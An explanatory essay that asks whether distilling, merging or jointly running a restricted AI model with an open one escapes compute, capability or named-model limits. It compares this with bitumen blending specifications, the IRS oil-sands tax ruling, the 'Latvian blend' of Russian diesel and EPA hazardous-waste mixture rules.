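# Synbit blending and AI thresholds: can mixing an open model with a restricted one evade limits set on either?

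## Limits on AI models and the ways models can be combined

Anthropic, a US developer, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted, because the model's skill in cybersecurity and biology could be used for harm as well as good, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anyone can download and alter Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Leaving aside what its contract with Anthropic allows, a vetted organisation could have Mythos write a large set of worked answers, train a copy of Kimi on them and post the new model online. That model would have Kimi's structure and would have started from Kimi's weights, but it could do some of what Mythos can do. Would the restriction on Mythos apply to the new model?

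Bitumen, the very thick oil from oil sands, will not flow through a pipeline by itself, so oil producers routinely add a lighter oil, called diluent, until the mixture meets the pipeline's limits. When the diluent is synthetic crude oil, the blend is called synbit. In the analogy with AI, the restricted model is the bitumen and the open model is the diluent. The blend still contains all the bitumen that went into it, and the worry is that a combined model might likewise meet a limit while keeping the restricted model's capability.

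### Weights, compute and why regulators count operations

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run, copy or change the model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose trained weights anyone may download and run. Outsiders can use Claude or GPT, by contrast, only through the developer's interface. A model is "restricted" if a developer or a government limits its weights or its use.

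The best open models are not far behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The open model in a combination is therefore nearly as strong as the restricted one in general ability, and someone who waits a few months may get from an open model alone what combining the two would give now. The gap in a single area, such as finding software flaws, could be much wider than the overall index suggests.

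Developers set a model's weights by training it. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps such as one multiplication), however fast the chips are. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Estimates usually cover only pre-training, the stage in which the model acquires its general knowledge from a huge and varied dataset. Fine-tuning, a later adjustment on a smaller set of examples, typically takes under 1% of the original training cost, according to a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues cited in the same paper.

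Regulators want to know how dangerous a model could be, but nobody can determine that by inspecting its weights. They use training compute instead because of scaling laws, the observation that models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data, more weights and more operations. Compute is also practical to regulate, since a developer can estimate it before training, an auditor can verify it afterwards, and the largest training runs cost so much that a threshold set at that level doesn't affect universities and small firms. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues want compute thresholds to be used only to identify models for closer scrutiny.

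Training compute is only a loose proxy for capability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). When a developer publishes too little about a training run, the research group Epoch AI infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error that would put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold of 10^25. The method would probably be less accurate for a combined model, because its scores would partly reflect the compute used to train the models it was made from.

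### Three kinds of limit

A compute threshold imposes duties on the developer of any model whose training took more than a set number of operations. These duties include evaluating the model's capabilities, reporting to the authorities and tracking incidents, but the model remains legal. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force, while the US government has revoked an order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*).

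*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that someone monitors, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must stay harmless. Combining models makes the second condition harder to meet. If somebody can bring a model trained with little compute up to the level of one trained with a lot, being below the threshold no longer gives much assurance that a model is harmless.

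A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025. For a threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, its median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A restricted parent could eventually fall below such a moving threshold, and the question about its descendants would no longer arise.

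These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts training runs in its projections. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are therefore one entry, since DeepSeek produced R1 by training V3 further. A model made only by arithmetic on existing weights would not be counted.

A capability threshold ties duties or safeguards to how a model performs in tests. In addition to its compute threshold, EU law allows benchmarks or a decision of the European Commission to establish that a model poses systemic risk, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos is also based on capability, but a model's safeguards can change its test scores. Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is on general release, are the same underlying model, except that Fable has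 safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Mythos scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards stepped in. This gap is tiny, but it could be large on a test of attack skills, and someone who holds the weights of an open model can often remove its safeguards.

Governments can also restrict a model by name. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The company switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), its other models stayed available, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find flaws in a codebase, the ability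 that seemed to have prompted the order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, a capability test would have grouped the two restricted models with others that the order left unrestricted. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A list of names is easy to apply, but whether it covers a model made from a listed one depends on the wording.

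### Three ways of combining models

Weight merging combines two or more models into one by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method averages them number by number, so models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ produce a model with weights ½(θ₁ + θ₂). This requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than either parent (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*). However, two models trained separately from scratch may hold the same skill in different places, and a plain average of them usually performs terribly, so people mostly merge models that share a common ancestor. Merging also requires the weights of every model involved, so only Anthropic could merge a model like Mythos, barring a theft or a leak.

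Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The organisation in the opening example did this with Kimi and Mythos. The student can have a different design from the teacher and far fewer weights. Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a model with 13 billion weights that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Distillation requires a student to train and a good supply of the teacher's outputs, but not access to the teacher's weights. Developers sell outputs to their customers, so distillation is open to many more people than merging.

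In joint use, both models stay unchanged and work on parts of one task. *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sorts 26 methods of combining models by what passes between them. A program may send each question to whichever model suits it, the models may read and criticise each other's drafts, or a program may average their probabilities for the next word. The remaining methods work on the models' weights and are mostly forms of merging. In tests with small models, the methods beat the uncombined models in 61.0% of settings, with gains of up to 25.8%, so a gain is likely but not assured. Routing and exchanging text need only ordinary use of both models, such as a subscription to one and a download of the other. Averaging probabilities also requires the restricted model's developer to reveal them and the two models to share a vocabulary. Most joint use produces no new model, which makes rules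 that attach to models awkward to apply.

### What the limit measures, and when

Whether a limit applies to a combined model usually depends on what the limit measures and when someone measures it. Two older models illustrate the first factor. By Epoch AI's figures, training GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has not released, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, so only GPT-4 exceeds a limit of 10^25. Suppose someone distils GPT-4 into Qwen, using a further 1% of Qwen's original compute. If only the compute spent on the student counts, the total is about 8.0 × 10^24 and the new model is under the limit. If the teacher's training counts as well, the total is 2.9 × 10^25, well over the limit.

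Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators account for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model. With the full tenfold adjustment, the student would count as 8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the figure for GPT-4 itself, which suggests that a flat multiplier is too crude for a student this large. Under a capability threshold, the student is over the limit if it reaches the set test score, regardless of compute. A limit that named GPT-4 would not cover the student unless the text also mentioned derived models.

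Compute can also be counted twice when models are merged. If two models were fine-tuned from Qwen-2.5 72B, each model's total includes the 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP used to pre-train Qwen. Adding the two totals gives almost 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the 10^25 threshold, even though the pre-training happened only once.

Even with an agreed measure, the answer can depend on when a regulator applies it. A regulator who checks models at the end of pre-training will find Qwen under the threshold and have no reason to check it again. One who tests models at release could catch the distilled student, if its maker comes forward. Joint use starts only after both models are available, and Ansari found no duty in any of the compute-threshold regimes that applies to inference, the stage at which people run a trained model. Inference can add a good deal of capability. In Ansari's illustration, an ability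 that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts and reasons at length. To cover joint use, a regulator would have to measure it as it happens. The restricted model's developer is the obvious party to ask, but it sees only the requests that reach its own model.

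## How bitumen is blended to meet pipeline limits

A pipeline operator's limits on density and viscosity apply to the blend a shipper delivers, not to its separate ingredients. Bitumen alone would fail both limits. Its density is about 1,000 kg/m³, the same as water's, while the Trans Mountain, Keystone and Enbridge Mainline pipelines accept nothing above 940, according to the Canada Energy Regulator's *Western Canadian condensate is getting heavier, and the oil sands are adapting* (2020). The usual limit on viscosity, a liquid's resistance to flow, is 350 centistokes (cSt). It applies at a reference temperature for the line, because oil thins quickly as it warms. Water's viscosity is about 1 cSt, and cold bitumen's can reach a million. US pipelines have the same viscosity limit as Canadian ones, according to *Properties of Dilbit and Conventional Crude Oils* (2015), a study from the Alberta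 research institute AITF.

### Why bitumen will not flow

The oil sands began as ordinary oil that rose towards the surface, cooled and met groundwater. Over a very long time, microbes there consumed the molecules they could digest and left a tarry residue rich in resins and asphaltenes. These large molecules stick to one another and largely determine how thick an oil is. They make up 53% of Cold Lake Blend, a common diluted bitumen, and 7% of West Texas Intermediate, according to the National Academies' *Spills of Diluted Bitumen from Pipelines* (2016).

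Producers use heat to make bitumen flow out of the sand. Keeping a pipeline hot for thousands of kilometres is much harder, so they add diluent instead. The usual choice is condensate, a very light liquid that comes up with natural gas. Pentanes plus, a term used in many statistics, is nearly the same thing. The main alternative is synthetic crude, a light oil that plants called upgraders make from bitumen, so both halves of a barrel of synbit may have started as bitumen. Producers also use some butane and light crude.

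Dilbit is about 70% bitumen and 30% condensate, and synbit is about half bitumen and half synthetic crude, according to *Crude Oil Forecast, Markets & Transportation* (2014) by CAPP, the Canadian producers' association. The exact blend varies by project. IHS Markit's *Canadian oil sands diluent demand* gives 28% as the most common diluent share for dilbit. Bitumen that travels by rail needs less diluent, or none.

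### Density averages, but viscosity does not

The density of a blend is roughly the average of its components' densities, weighted by volume. Half a cubic metre of bitumen at 1,010 kg/m³ weighs 505 kg, and half a cubic metre of synthetic crude at 860 kg/m³ weighs 430 kg. Together they fill about one cubic metre and weigh 935 kg, so the blend's density is about 935 kg/m³, just under the limit of 940.

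Rearranging the same calculation shows how much diluent a shipper needs. If the bitumen has density *b* and the diluent has density *d*, the diluent must make up at least (*b* − 940)/(*b* − *d*) of the volume. For the synthetic crude above, that is 70/150, or 47%. For Alberta condensate, which averaged 748 kg/m³ in 2018, it is 70/262, or 27%. The blend needs more synthetic crude than condensate because synthetic crude is closer to bitumen in density.

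Viscosity behaves quite differently. Suppose a shipper mixes equal masses of bitumen at 1,000,000 cSt and a diluent at 5 cSt. A plain average would be about 500,000 cSt, more than a thousand times the limit, but the actual blend is far thinner. Refiners have long estimated it with a rule called the Refutas equation, which averages the logarithm of the logarithm of each viscosity:

ln ln(ν + 0.8) = x₁ · ln ln(ν₁ + 0.8) + x₂ · ln ln(ν₂ + 0.8)

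Here ν is the viscosity of the blend in cSt, ν₁ and ν₂ are the viscosities of the ingredients, and x₁ and x₂ are their shares of the mass. The double logarithm is 2.626 for the bitumen and 0.564 for the diluent, so with equal masses the average is 1.595. Taking the exponential twice gives about 4.93 and then about 138. Subtracting 0.8 gives a blend viscosity of about 137 cSt, well within the limit.

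The bitumen's viscosity has little effect on the blend's viscosity. If the bitumen were at 260,000 cSt instead of a million, the blend would be at 107 cSt. The equal-volume blend from the density example is 54% bitumen by mass, because bitumen is denser. Its viscosity under the rule is about 210 cSt, so it passes both limits.

This also explains the two recipes. With synthetic crude at 5 cSt, the viscosity limit requires about 46% diluent by volume and the density limit 47%, so a blend that meets one limit nearly meets the other. With condensate at 1 cSt, the density limit requires only 27% diluent, but the viscosity limit requires about a third. Dilbit therefore tends to be less dense than the limit allows, and viscosity determines how much condensate is added.

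These are estimates, and the industry no longer trusts the older formulas for Alberta oil. In 2017 the Canadian Crude Quality Technical Association compared the known models with measured blends of Alberta bitumen and diluent and found none of them ideal. It then fitted a new model to 668 data points by multiple linear regression, according to *Blend Viscosity*, a page on Crude Monitor, a Canadian site that publishes crude oil test results. The site offers a calculator based on the new model, for rough estimates only. Predicting a merged AI model's test scores from those of its parents would probably also require measuring many mergers.

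### Why condensate won

Diluting bitumen with condensate takes less pipeline space than diluting it with synthetic crude. Shipping 100 barrels of bitumen fills 143 barrels of pipeline space as 70:30 dilbit and 200 as 50:50 synbit. The extra space is useful if the producer wants to ship synthetic crude anyway, and the National Academies note that conventional heavy-oil refineries can process synbit efficiently. But synthetic crude is made by upgrading bitumen, so the number of upgraders limits its supply. Condensate has to come from gas fields or from the United States, so a shipper's choice depends a good deal on which diluent is available nearby and at what price.

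In the mid-2000s, condensate looked likely to run short. Canadian producers shipped 87,000 barrels of synbit a day in 2005, up from 6,000 in 2001. CAPP's *Canadian Crude Oil Production and Supply Forecast 2006* (2006) projected that this would rise to 1.46 million by 2020, overtaking dilbit. In a second scenario, which assumed a new pipeline to import condensate, it projected 772,000 for 2020.

The expected diluent shortage never came. Gas producers moved into rock formations rich in liquids, such as the Montney and the Duvernay, and Alberta's output of condensate and pentanes plus nearly tripled, from 119,000 barrels a day in 2011 to 343,000 in 2021. The Southern Lights pipeline began bringing diluent from Illinois in 2010, and the Cochin pipeline followed in 2014. Supply from the three largest sources, all mostly condensate, reached 678,000 barrels a day in 2021, according to the Canada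 Energy Regulator's *Diluent is a growing share of total crude oil supply* (2022), which lists synthetic crude among the smaller sources. Some diluent returns to Alberta after US buyers separate it from the bitumen.

Figures for 2024 suggest that little of Alberta's bitumen was shipped as synbit. The province sent out 2.03 million barrels a day of non-upgraded bitumen, along with 751,100 barrels a day of pentanes plus as diluent, according to the Alberta Energy Regulator's *Crude Bitumen Demand* (2025). At the usual dilbit ratios, that much diluent could dilute 1.75 to 1.93 million barrels of bitumen. The remaining 100,000 to 280,000 barrels a day would have to include all the bitumen in synbit, as well as whatever went by rail with little or no diluent. This estimate is rough, but it is well below the 800,000 or so barrels a day of bitumen in synbit that CAPP's higher forecast implied by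 2020.

Individual projects have switched too. Surmont, a ConocoPhillips site in northern Alberta, used to contribute to the synbit pool but now produces bitumen diluted with condensate, according to ConocoPhillips' *Surmont the journey to 500 million barrels*.

### The synbit specification

Synbit still has its own pool on Enbridge's system, under the code SYB. A pool is a shared stock of similar oils from several producers, and every stream that goes into it has to meet the pool's specification. The current one is in Enbridge's *Quality Pooling Specification Package* (2025). These are its main entries:

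| Property | Value for each stream | Kind of entry | Enbridge's response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 904 to 940 kg/m³ | Limit | Delayed shut-in |
| Viscosity | 100 to 350 cSt | Limit | Delayed shut-in |
| Total olefins | Under 1% by mass | Limit, no blending | Immediate shut-in |
| Organic chlorides | Under 1 part per million | Limit, no blending | Immediate shut-in |
| Acid number | Above 1.1 mg KOH/g | Typical value | Notification |
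| Nickel | Under 65 mg/L | Typical value | Notification |
| Vanadium | Under 172 mg/L | Typical value | Notification |

Density and viscosity have minimums as well as maximums, so a shipper can also fail by adding too much diluent. A stream outside the range keeps its place at first, while Enbridge notifies the shipper and tests more often. Enbridge then uses the results to decide on the consequences.

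Enbridge treats the entries for acidity, nickel and vanadium as typical values, which are weaker than limits. It expects a stream to match them but accepts that the stream may sometimes fall outside them. The acidity entry is a minimum because the SYB pool is for high-acid crude, Enbridge's class for heavy oil with an acid number above 1.1. In Enbridge's two pools for conventional heavy oil, 1.1 is the maximum.

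Typical values can also drift. Enbridge's *Synbit Blend (SYB) Pool Quality Specifications* (2024) lists typical values for the whole pool of 45 mg/L for nickel and 119 mg/L for vanadium. A year later these were 50 and 132 mg/L. Both are well within what Enbridge expects of a single stream, and since they come from a few random samples, the rise may not mean much.

Enbridge also controls the ingredients. Producers may dilute SYB streams only with one or more of nine listed synthetic crudes, not with condensate. To get a new stream approved, a producer must submit an assay, a detailed laboratory analysis, of the raw bitumen. An AI regulator would do something similar if it asked for test results on a restricted parent model before approving a model made from it.

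For olefins and organic chlorides, the specification adds that "blending should not occur". A producer whose stream exceeds one of these limits may not dilute it with cleaner oil to meet the limit. Enbridge stops taking the stream immediately, and the producer needs a third-party certificate of analysis before it can deliver again. The same note appears for these two properties in Enbridge's other pools, and for mercury in the condensate pool, where Enbridge only monitors and reports the level.

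Enbridge gives no reason for the ban, but the chemistry suggests that it protects refinery equipment. Olefins are reactive hydrocarbons that are nearly absent from natural crude but form when processors break down heavy oil with heat. They can later link together into gums that foul a refinery's equipment. Organic chlorides aren't a normal part of crude either, and usually come from solvents or other oilfield chemicals. In a refinery they can turn into hydrochloric acid, which corrodes steel.

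Dilution would do little about either problem. Suppose a stream contains 3 parts per million of organic chlorides, three times the limit. Mixed with three times its mass of clean oil, it would test at 0.75 and pass, but the refinery would still receive all of the chlorine. The sensible remedy is to find the source of the contamination and stop it, and blending would hide that source. Viscosity is different, because thinning a thick oil removes the difficulty of pumping it. An AI rule modelled on the no-blending note would apply to a restricted model and to everything made from it, regardless of how the combined model scored.

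### What happens when the diluent evaporates

A blend that passes at the start of the pipeline stays within the limits only as long as it keeps its diluent. If it spills, the lightest molecules start to evaporate at once. The National Academies give figures for Cold Lake Blend at successive stages of this process, alongside undiluted bitumen:

| Oil | Density (g/cm³) | Viscosity (mPa·s) |
|---|---|---|
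| Diluted bitumen, fresh | 0.92 | 270 |
| After losing 15% of its mass | 0.98 | 6,300 |
| After losing 30% of its mass | 1.002 | 50,000 |
| Undiluted bitumen, fresh | 0.998 | 260,000 |

For oils this dense, a value in mPa·s is close to the value in cSt. By the last stage, the spilled oil is as dense as bitumen and slightly denser than fresh water. Its viscosity is still only about a fifth of bitumen's, so some of the diluent's effect remains, but it is stickier than bitumen. In a test of how much oil clings to a steel needle, fresh dilbit left 98 grams per square metre, undiluted bitumen left 575, and dilbit that had lost 20% of its mass left 1,580.

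For the first few days, a dilbit spill behaves much like an ordinary crude spill, and the usual containment methods work. After that, the oil begins to pick up sediment and sink. But burning the oil on the water works only in the first 24 hours, and chemical dispersants do almost nothing after 6 to 12 hours, whereas they can still work on light and medium crudes after three days. The National Academies concluded that spills of diluted bitumen are "in a class by themselves" and need a different immediate response.

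How soon the residue forms depends on the diluent. Condensate evaporates easily, so dilbit thickens quickly. Synthetic crude contains fewer very light molecules, so synbit should thicken more slowly. The figures in the table are for dilbit only.

On 25 July 2010 an Enbridge pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and roughly 20,000 barrels of diluted bitumen ran into a creek and then the Kalamazoo River. Crews skimmed off much of the floating oil, but as the diluent evaporated, some of the oil mixed with sediment and sank to the riverbed, where floating barriers could not contain it. The cleanup cost Enbridge more than a billion dollars, and three years after the spill the US Environmental Protection Agency was still ordering the company to dredge. By then the US tax authority had decided that oil of this kind did not count as crude oil under the tax that pays for spill cleanups.

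### Concentration and total quantity

Diluent changes how a blend flows and how concentrated everything in it is, but it doesn't remove anything. Mixing a tonne of bitumen that is 5% sulphur, a fairly typical figure, with a tonne of synthetic crude at 0.2% gives a blend that is 2.6% sulphur. The concentration is about half that of the bitumen, but the total amount of sulphur has risen from 50 kg to 52 kg because the synthetic crude contains 2 kg. If the bitumen also contained 200 grams of vanadium and the synthetic crude none, the vanadium concentration would fall from 200 to 100 parts per million, but the blend would still contain all 200 grams.

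A sample from the SYB pool in November 2025 contained 3.63% sulphur, 53 mg/kg of nickel and 139 mg/kg of vanadium, according to Crude Monitor's *Synbit Blend*. At that sample's density, 100,000 barrels would hold about 537 tonnes of sulphur, 2 tonnes of vanadium and 0.8 tonnes of nickel. A refinery has to remove most of this or leave it in its heavier products. The SYB specification doesn't include sulphur.

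Adding enough of a cleaner material can always bring a blend under a concentration limit, unless the rule forbids it, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of a contaminant such as sulphur. Training compute adds up like total sulphur if a regulator counts the compute used for every parent model. Capability is closer to viscosity, because adding up the values for the ingredients doesn't give the value for the blend.

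## Tax, sanctions and waste laws that had to classify a mixture

In January 2011, less than six months after the Marshall spill, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that a refiner did not owe the federal oil-spill tax on crude it imported from the oil sands. The tax feeds the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which the government uses to respond to spills of all kinds of oil, including diluted bitumen. The dispute was over how the law classified the crude, so measuring its density or viscosity could not settle it. Oil traders faced a similar problem with Russian diesel in 2022, and US hazardous-waste regulators have been arguing about another since 1980.

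### Oil-sands crude and the oil-spill tax

The tax applied to crude oil that reached a US refinery and to petroleum products that entered the country. Its rate was 5 cents a barrel when collection began in 1990, 8 cents at the time of the IRS decision and 9 cents from 2017. The U.S. Code's *Imposition of tax* defines "crude oil" only as including condensates and natural gasoline, and it does not mention bitumen.

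The refiner imported synthetic crude and bitumen thinned with diluent, both from the oil sands. It called both liquids "tar sands", an older name for the oil sands themselves, and the IRS's *National Office Technical Advice Memorandum* (2011) does the same. The IRS found the statute unclear, so it turned to a 1980 report in which the House Ways and Means Committee had explained that "crude oil" left out synthetic petroleum, and had listed "shale oil, liquids from coal, tar sands, or biomass" as examples. The IRS took this as evidence that Congress meant to exempt tar sands, and concluded that the refiner owed no tax on either liquid.

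The refiner processed the oil-sands liquids just as it processed ordinary crude, and the finished products were no different. The IRS recorded both facts, which favored treating the liquids as crude, but gave them no weight. Ramseur (2015) adds in *Oil Sands and the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, a report for Congress, that it is unclear whether the IRS meant the sands themselves or the liquids that producers get from them.

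Ramseur also found a likely reason for the committee's wording. In the early 1980s Congress was using the tax code to subsidise synthetic fuels, and liquid from tar sands generally counted as one. The industry hardly needed that help by 2014, when the United States imported about 507 million barrels of oil-sands crude from Canada, roughly 14% of its crude imports. The committee's sentence from 1980 still determined how the tax applied to that crude.

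Blends made the exemption harder to apply. The IRS added that any crude oil or petroleum product mixed with tar sands remained taxable. Ramseur reads this to mean that the condensate in dilbit is taxable and the bitumen is not. At 8 cents a barrel, the tax on a barrel of 70:30 dilbit would then be 2.4 cents. Synbit would be exempt if its synthetic crude also came from the oil sands, since both halves would be exempt. But the refiner had used "tar sands" to mean the whole diluted stream, including the diluent. If the IRS used the term the same way, dilbit would be exempt too. Ramseur's reading fits the statute better, because condensate is one of the few things the definition names.

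The IRS did tax a mixture by its parts in another case. Bland (2014), in *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund (OSLTF) tax and Ethanol Mixture Imports*, considered a fuel of 90% plant-based ethanol and 10% gasoline. Ethanol and gasoline separate readily, so Bland treated them as two substances and applied the tax only to the gasoline, or 0.8 cents per barrel of the mixture. Bland declined to say whether the answer would change for a mixture with more gasoline. Separability would also be an argument for taxing dilbit by its parts, since some US buyers already recover the diluent.

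The term "shale oil" on the committee's list also caused trouble because it has two meanings. It can mean a liquid made from kerogen, a solid found in a rock called oil shale. It can also mean ordinary crude trapped in tight rock, which American drillers now produce in large volumes. Taxpayers argued that the 1980 sentence exempted this crude too, and *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax and Bakken Oil* (Beker, 2014) addresses the question for the Bakken, one of the largest such formations.

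The fund can pay for oil-sands spills even though, under the exemption, nothing was paid into it for that oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which governs spending from the fund, covers "oil of any kind or in any form".

The sums were modest, though. Ramseur estimated that if no importer of Canadian oil-sands crude was paying, the fund missed about $41 million in 2014, compared with the $495 million the tax raised. Some importers did pay. ExxonMobil, for example, said it had paid the tax on the oil that its pipeline spilled in Mayflower, Arkansas, in 2013. The company responsible for a spill also pays for the cleanup first, and the government can recover much of what the fund spends. The fund is most exposed when costs exceed the company's liability cap. The cap for a pipeline was $350 million when Enbridge put the costs of its Michigan spill at $1.2 billion, but a company loses the cap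 if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill.

Congress could have closed the gap by amending one definition, and members have repeatedly tried to do so. Bills failed in 2013 and 2014, the Obama administration proposed the change in several budgets, and senators offered four amendments to a pipeline bill in 2015. Senator Edward J. Markey's *Legislation would reverse IRS ruling* (2021) announced another attempt and cited an official estimate that the change would raise $665 million over ten years.

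The latest Senate version, the *Tar Sands Tax Loophole Elimination Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would add "any bitumen or bituminous mixture" to the definition of crude oil, along with any oil derived from either. It would also delete a phrase that limits domestic crude to oil "from a well", since companies mine much of the oil sands. The Treasury could add other fuels by regulation if spilling them would pose a significant hazard, so Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law for each one. The House version has not advanced since it was referred to committee on 18 March 2025, according to Congress Docket's *Tar Sands Tax Loophole Elimination Act* (2025).

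The oil-spill tax lapsed when its 9-cent rate expired on 31 December 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), and The Tax Adviser reported that it was still lapsed in June 2026. The fund it finances had $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) notes that some may see no need for more money.

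The exemption still matters because the same section of the tax code imposes a second charge, now 18 cents a barrel, for the Superfund programme, which cleans up contaminated land. That charge was dormant in 2011 and returned in 2023. It depends on the same definition of crude oil, so the IRS's reading should now save an importer that amount on each exempt barrel, more than twice what it saved in 2011.

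### The Latvian blend

In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Shell apologised for buying a cargo of discounted Russian crude and promised to withdraw from Russian oil in stages. Its new purchase terms barred goods of Russian origin but counted a cargo as Russian only if at least half its volume came from Russia, so a cargo that was 49.99% Russian was acceptable.

Traders called such cargoes the "Latvian blend". Typically, diesel went from Primorsk, a Russian port near St Petersburg, to Ventspils in Latvia, where a terminal mixed it with diesel from elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *The Backdoor That Keeps Russian Oil Flowing Into Europe*. Other traders mixed theirs in the Netherlands or from ship to ship at sea. The name echoed the "Malaysian blend" and "Singapore blend" under which traders in Asia had sold Iranian and Venezuelan crude despite sanctions.

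The EU had not yet restricted purchases of Russian oil, so Shell had no European sanctions to evade and could legally have bought an entirely Russian cargo. Its 50% threshold was a promise to the public, which Shell could set at any level. TotalEnergies and Repsol had already chosen stricter terms that excluded any Russian content.

The cut-off also did little to reduce Russian sales. Suppose a trader has 30,000 barrels of Russian diesel. To bring the Russian share to 49.99%, the trader adds 30,012 barrels from somewhere else and sells 60,012 barrels of a blend that counts as non-Russian. Russia would have sold the same amount if the buyer had bought the two lots separately. Unlike bitumen, diesel from Primorsk was already usable, so mixing it changed little except whether it counted as Russian.

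Oleg Ustenko, an economic adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote to Shell that the practice was an "accounting trick", gCaptain reported. Shell ended the practice on 27 April. Its new clause excluded any product of Russian origin, any product blended with one, and any shipment that started in Russia or passed through it. A Shell spokesperson confirmed the change in a Reuters report carried by Hart Energy. BP adopted a similar condition for goods produced "in whole or in part" in Russia, according to Argus Media's *BP, Shell tighten up on their Russian oil restrictions*. A week after Shell's change, as the EU proposed an import ban, Shell's chief executive said he thought the company was well ahead of any coming sanctions, S&P Global (2022) reported.

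The market's own rules changed more slowly. In April the Intercontinental Exchange still reminded traders that they could deliver diesel of any origin under its main European contract. On 1 June the price-reporting agency Platts removed Russian product from its standard European diesel cargo prices and began publishing a separate price for cargoes of all origins, according to S&P Global's *Platts excludes Russian-origin product from European diesel, gasoil cargo assessments June 1* (2022). Buyers who avoided Russian diesel could then see a different price from those who accepted it.

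The EU's ban on Russian oil took effect on 5 December 2022 for seaborne crude and on 5 February 2023 for refined products. It covers oil that originates in Russia or is exported from there, except for oil from other countries, chiefly Kazakhstan, that only passes through Russian ports. It has no 50% allowance, so a mixed cargo is not exempt merely because most of it came from elsewhere.

Refiners in India, Turkey and the Gulf also got around the sanctions legally by turning Russian crude into diesel and selling it to Europe. Oil Price's *Can Europe Block Russian Diesel Without Fueling a Supply Crunch?* (2025) described tracing the origin of every molecule as nearly impossible. Since 21 January 2026, the EU has nevertheless banned imports of fuel made from Russian crude, except from a few partner countries, and importers generally have to show where the crude came from.

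Britain, by contrast, issued a licence that permits imports of diesel and jet fuel made in third countries from Russian crude, which helps Indian refiners in particular, according to Kpler's *UK opens the door to Russian-origin products*. A cargo of Indian diesel could therefore now be legal to import into Britain but not into the Netherlands.

### The mixture rule for hazardous waste

US waste regulators had seen the danger of blending decades earlier. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides which wastes are hazardous. These wastes need costly handling from the moment a factory produces them until they are disposed of. A waste counts as hazardous if it shows a hazardous characteristic in a test, such as being corrosive or catching fire easily, or if it appears on one of EPA's lists, which include certain spent solvents and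 industrial sludges.

Under the mixture rule, a listed waste mixed with any other solid waste (a legal term that includes liquids) generally makes the whole mixture hazardous. If a factory stirs one tonne of listed sludge into 99 tonnes of harmless sludge, it has 100 tonnes of hazardous waste. The derived-from rule does the same for whatever comes out of treating, storing or disposing of a listed waste, such as the ash from burning it or the liquid that seeps out of a landfill. Both rules are in section 261.3 of EPA's regulations, the eCFR's *Definition of hazardous waste*. The legal scholar Gaba (1991) describes them as examples of EPA's general policy of presuming that a hazardous waste stays hazardous, whatever form it takes and whatever it is mixed with.

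Wastes that are hazardous only because of a test result need a different safeguard, since a mixture that passes the test is no longer hazardous under this definition. A watery waste counts as corrosive if its pH is 2 or below. Diluting a strong acid at pH 1 with water to a hundred times its volume would raise its pH to about 3, so it would pass.

Section 268.3 forbids anyone handling a waste subject to the land-disposal limits from diluting it as a substitute for adequate treatment. The factory may neutralise the acid, which destroys the property that made it dangerous, but may not add water until the waste passes the test. The section makes some allowance for wastewater plants that operate under water-pollution law, where combining streams is often part of genuine treatment.

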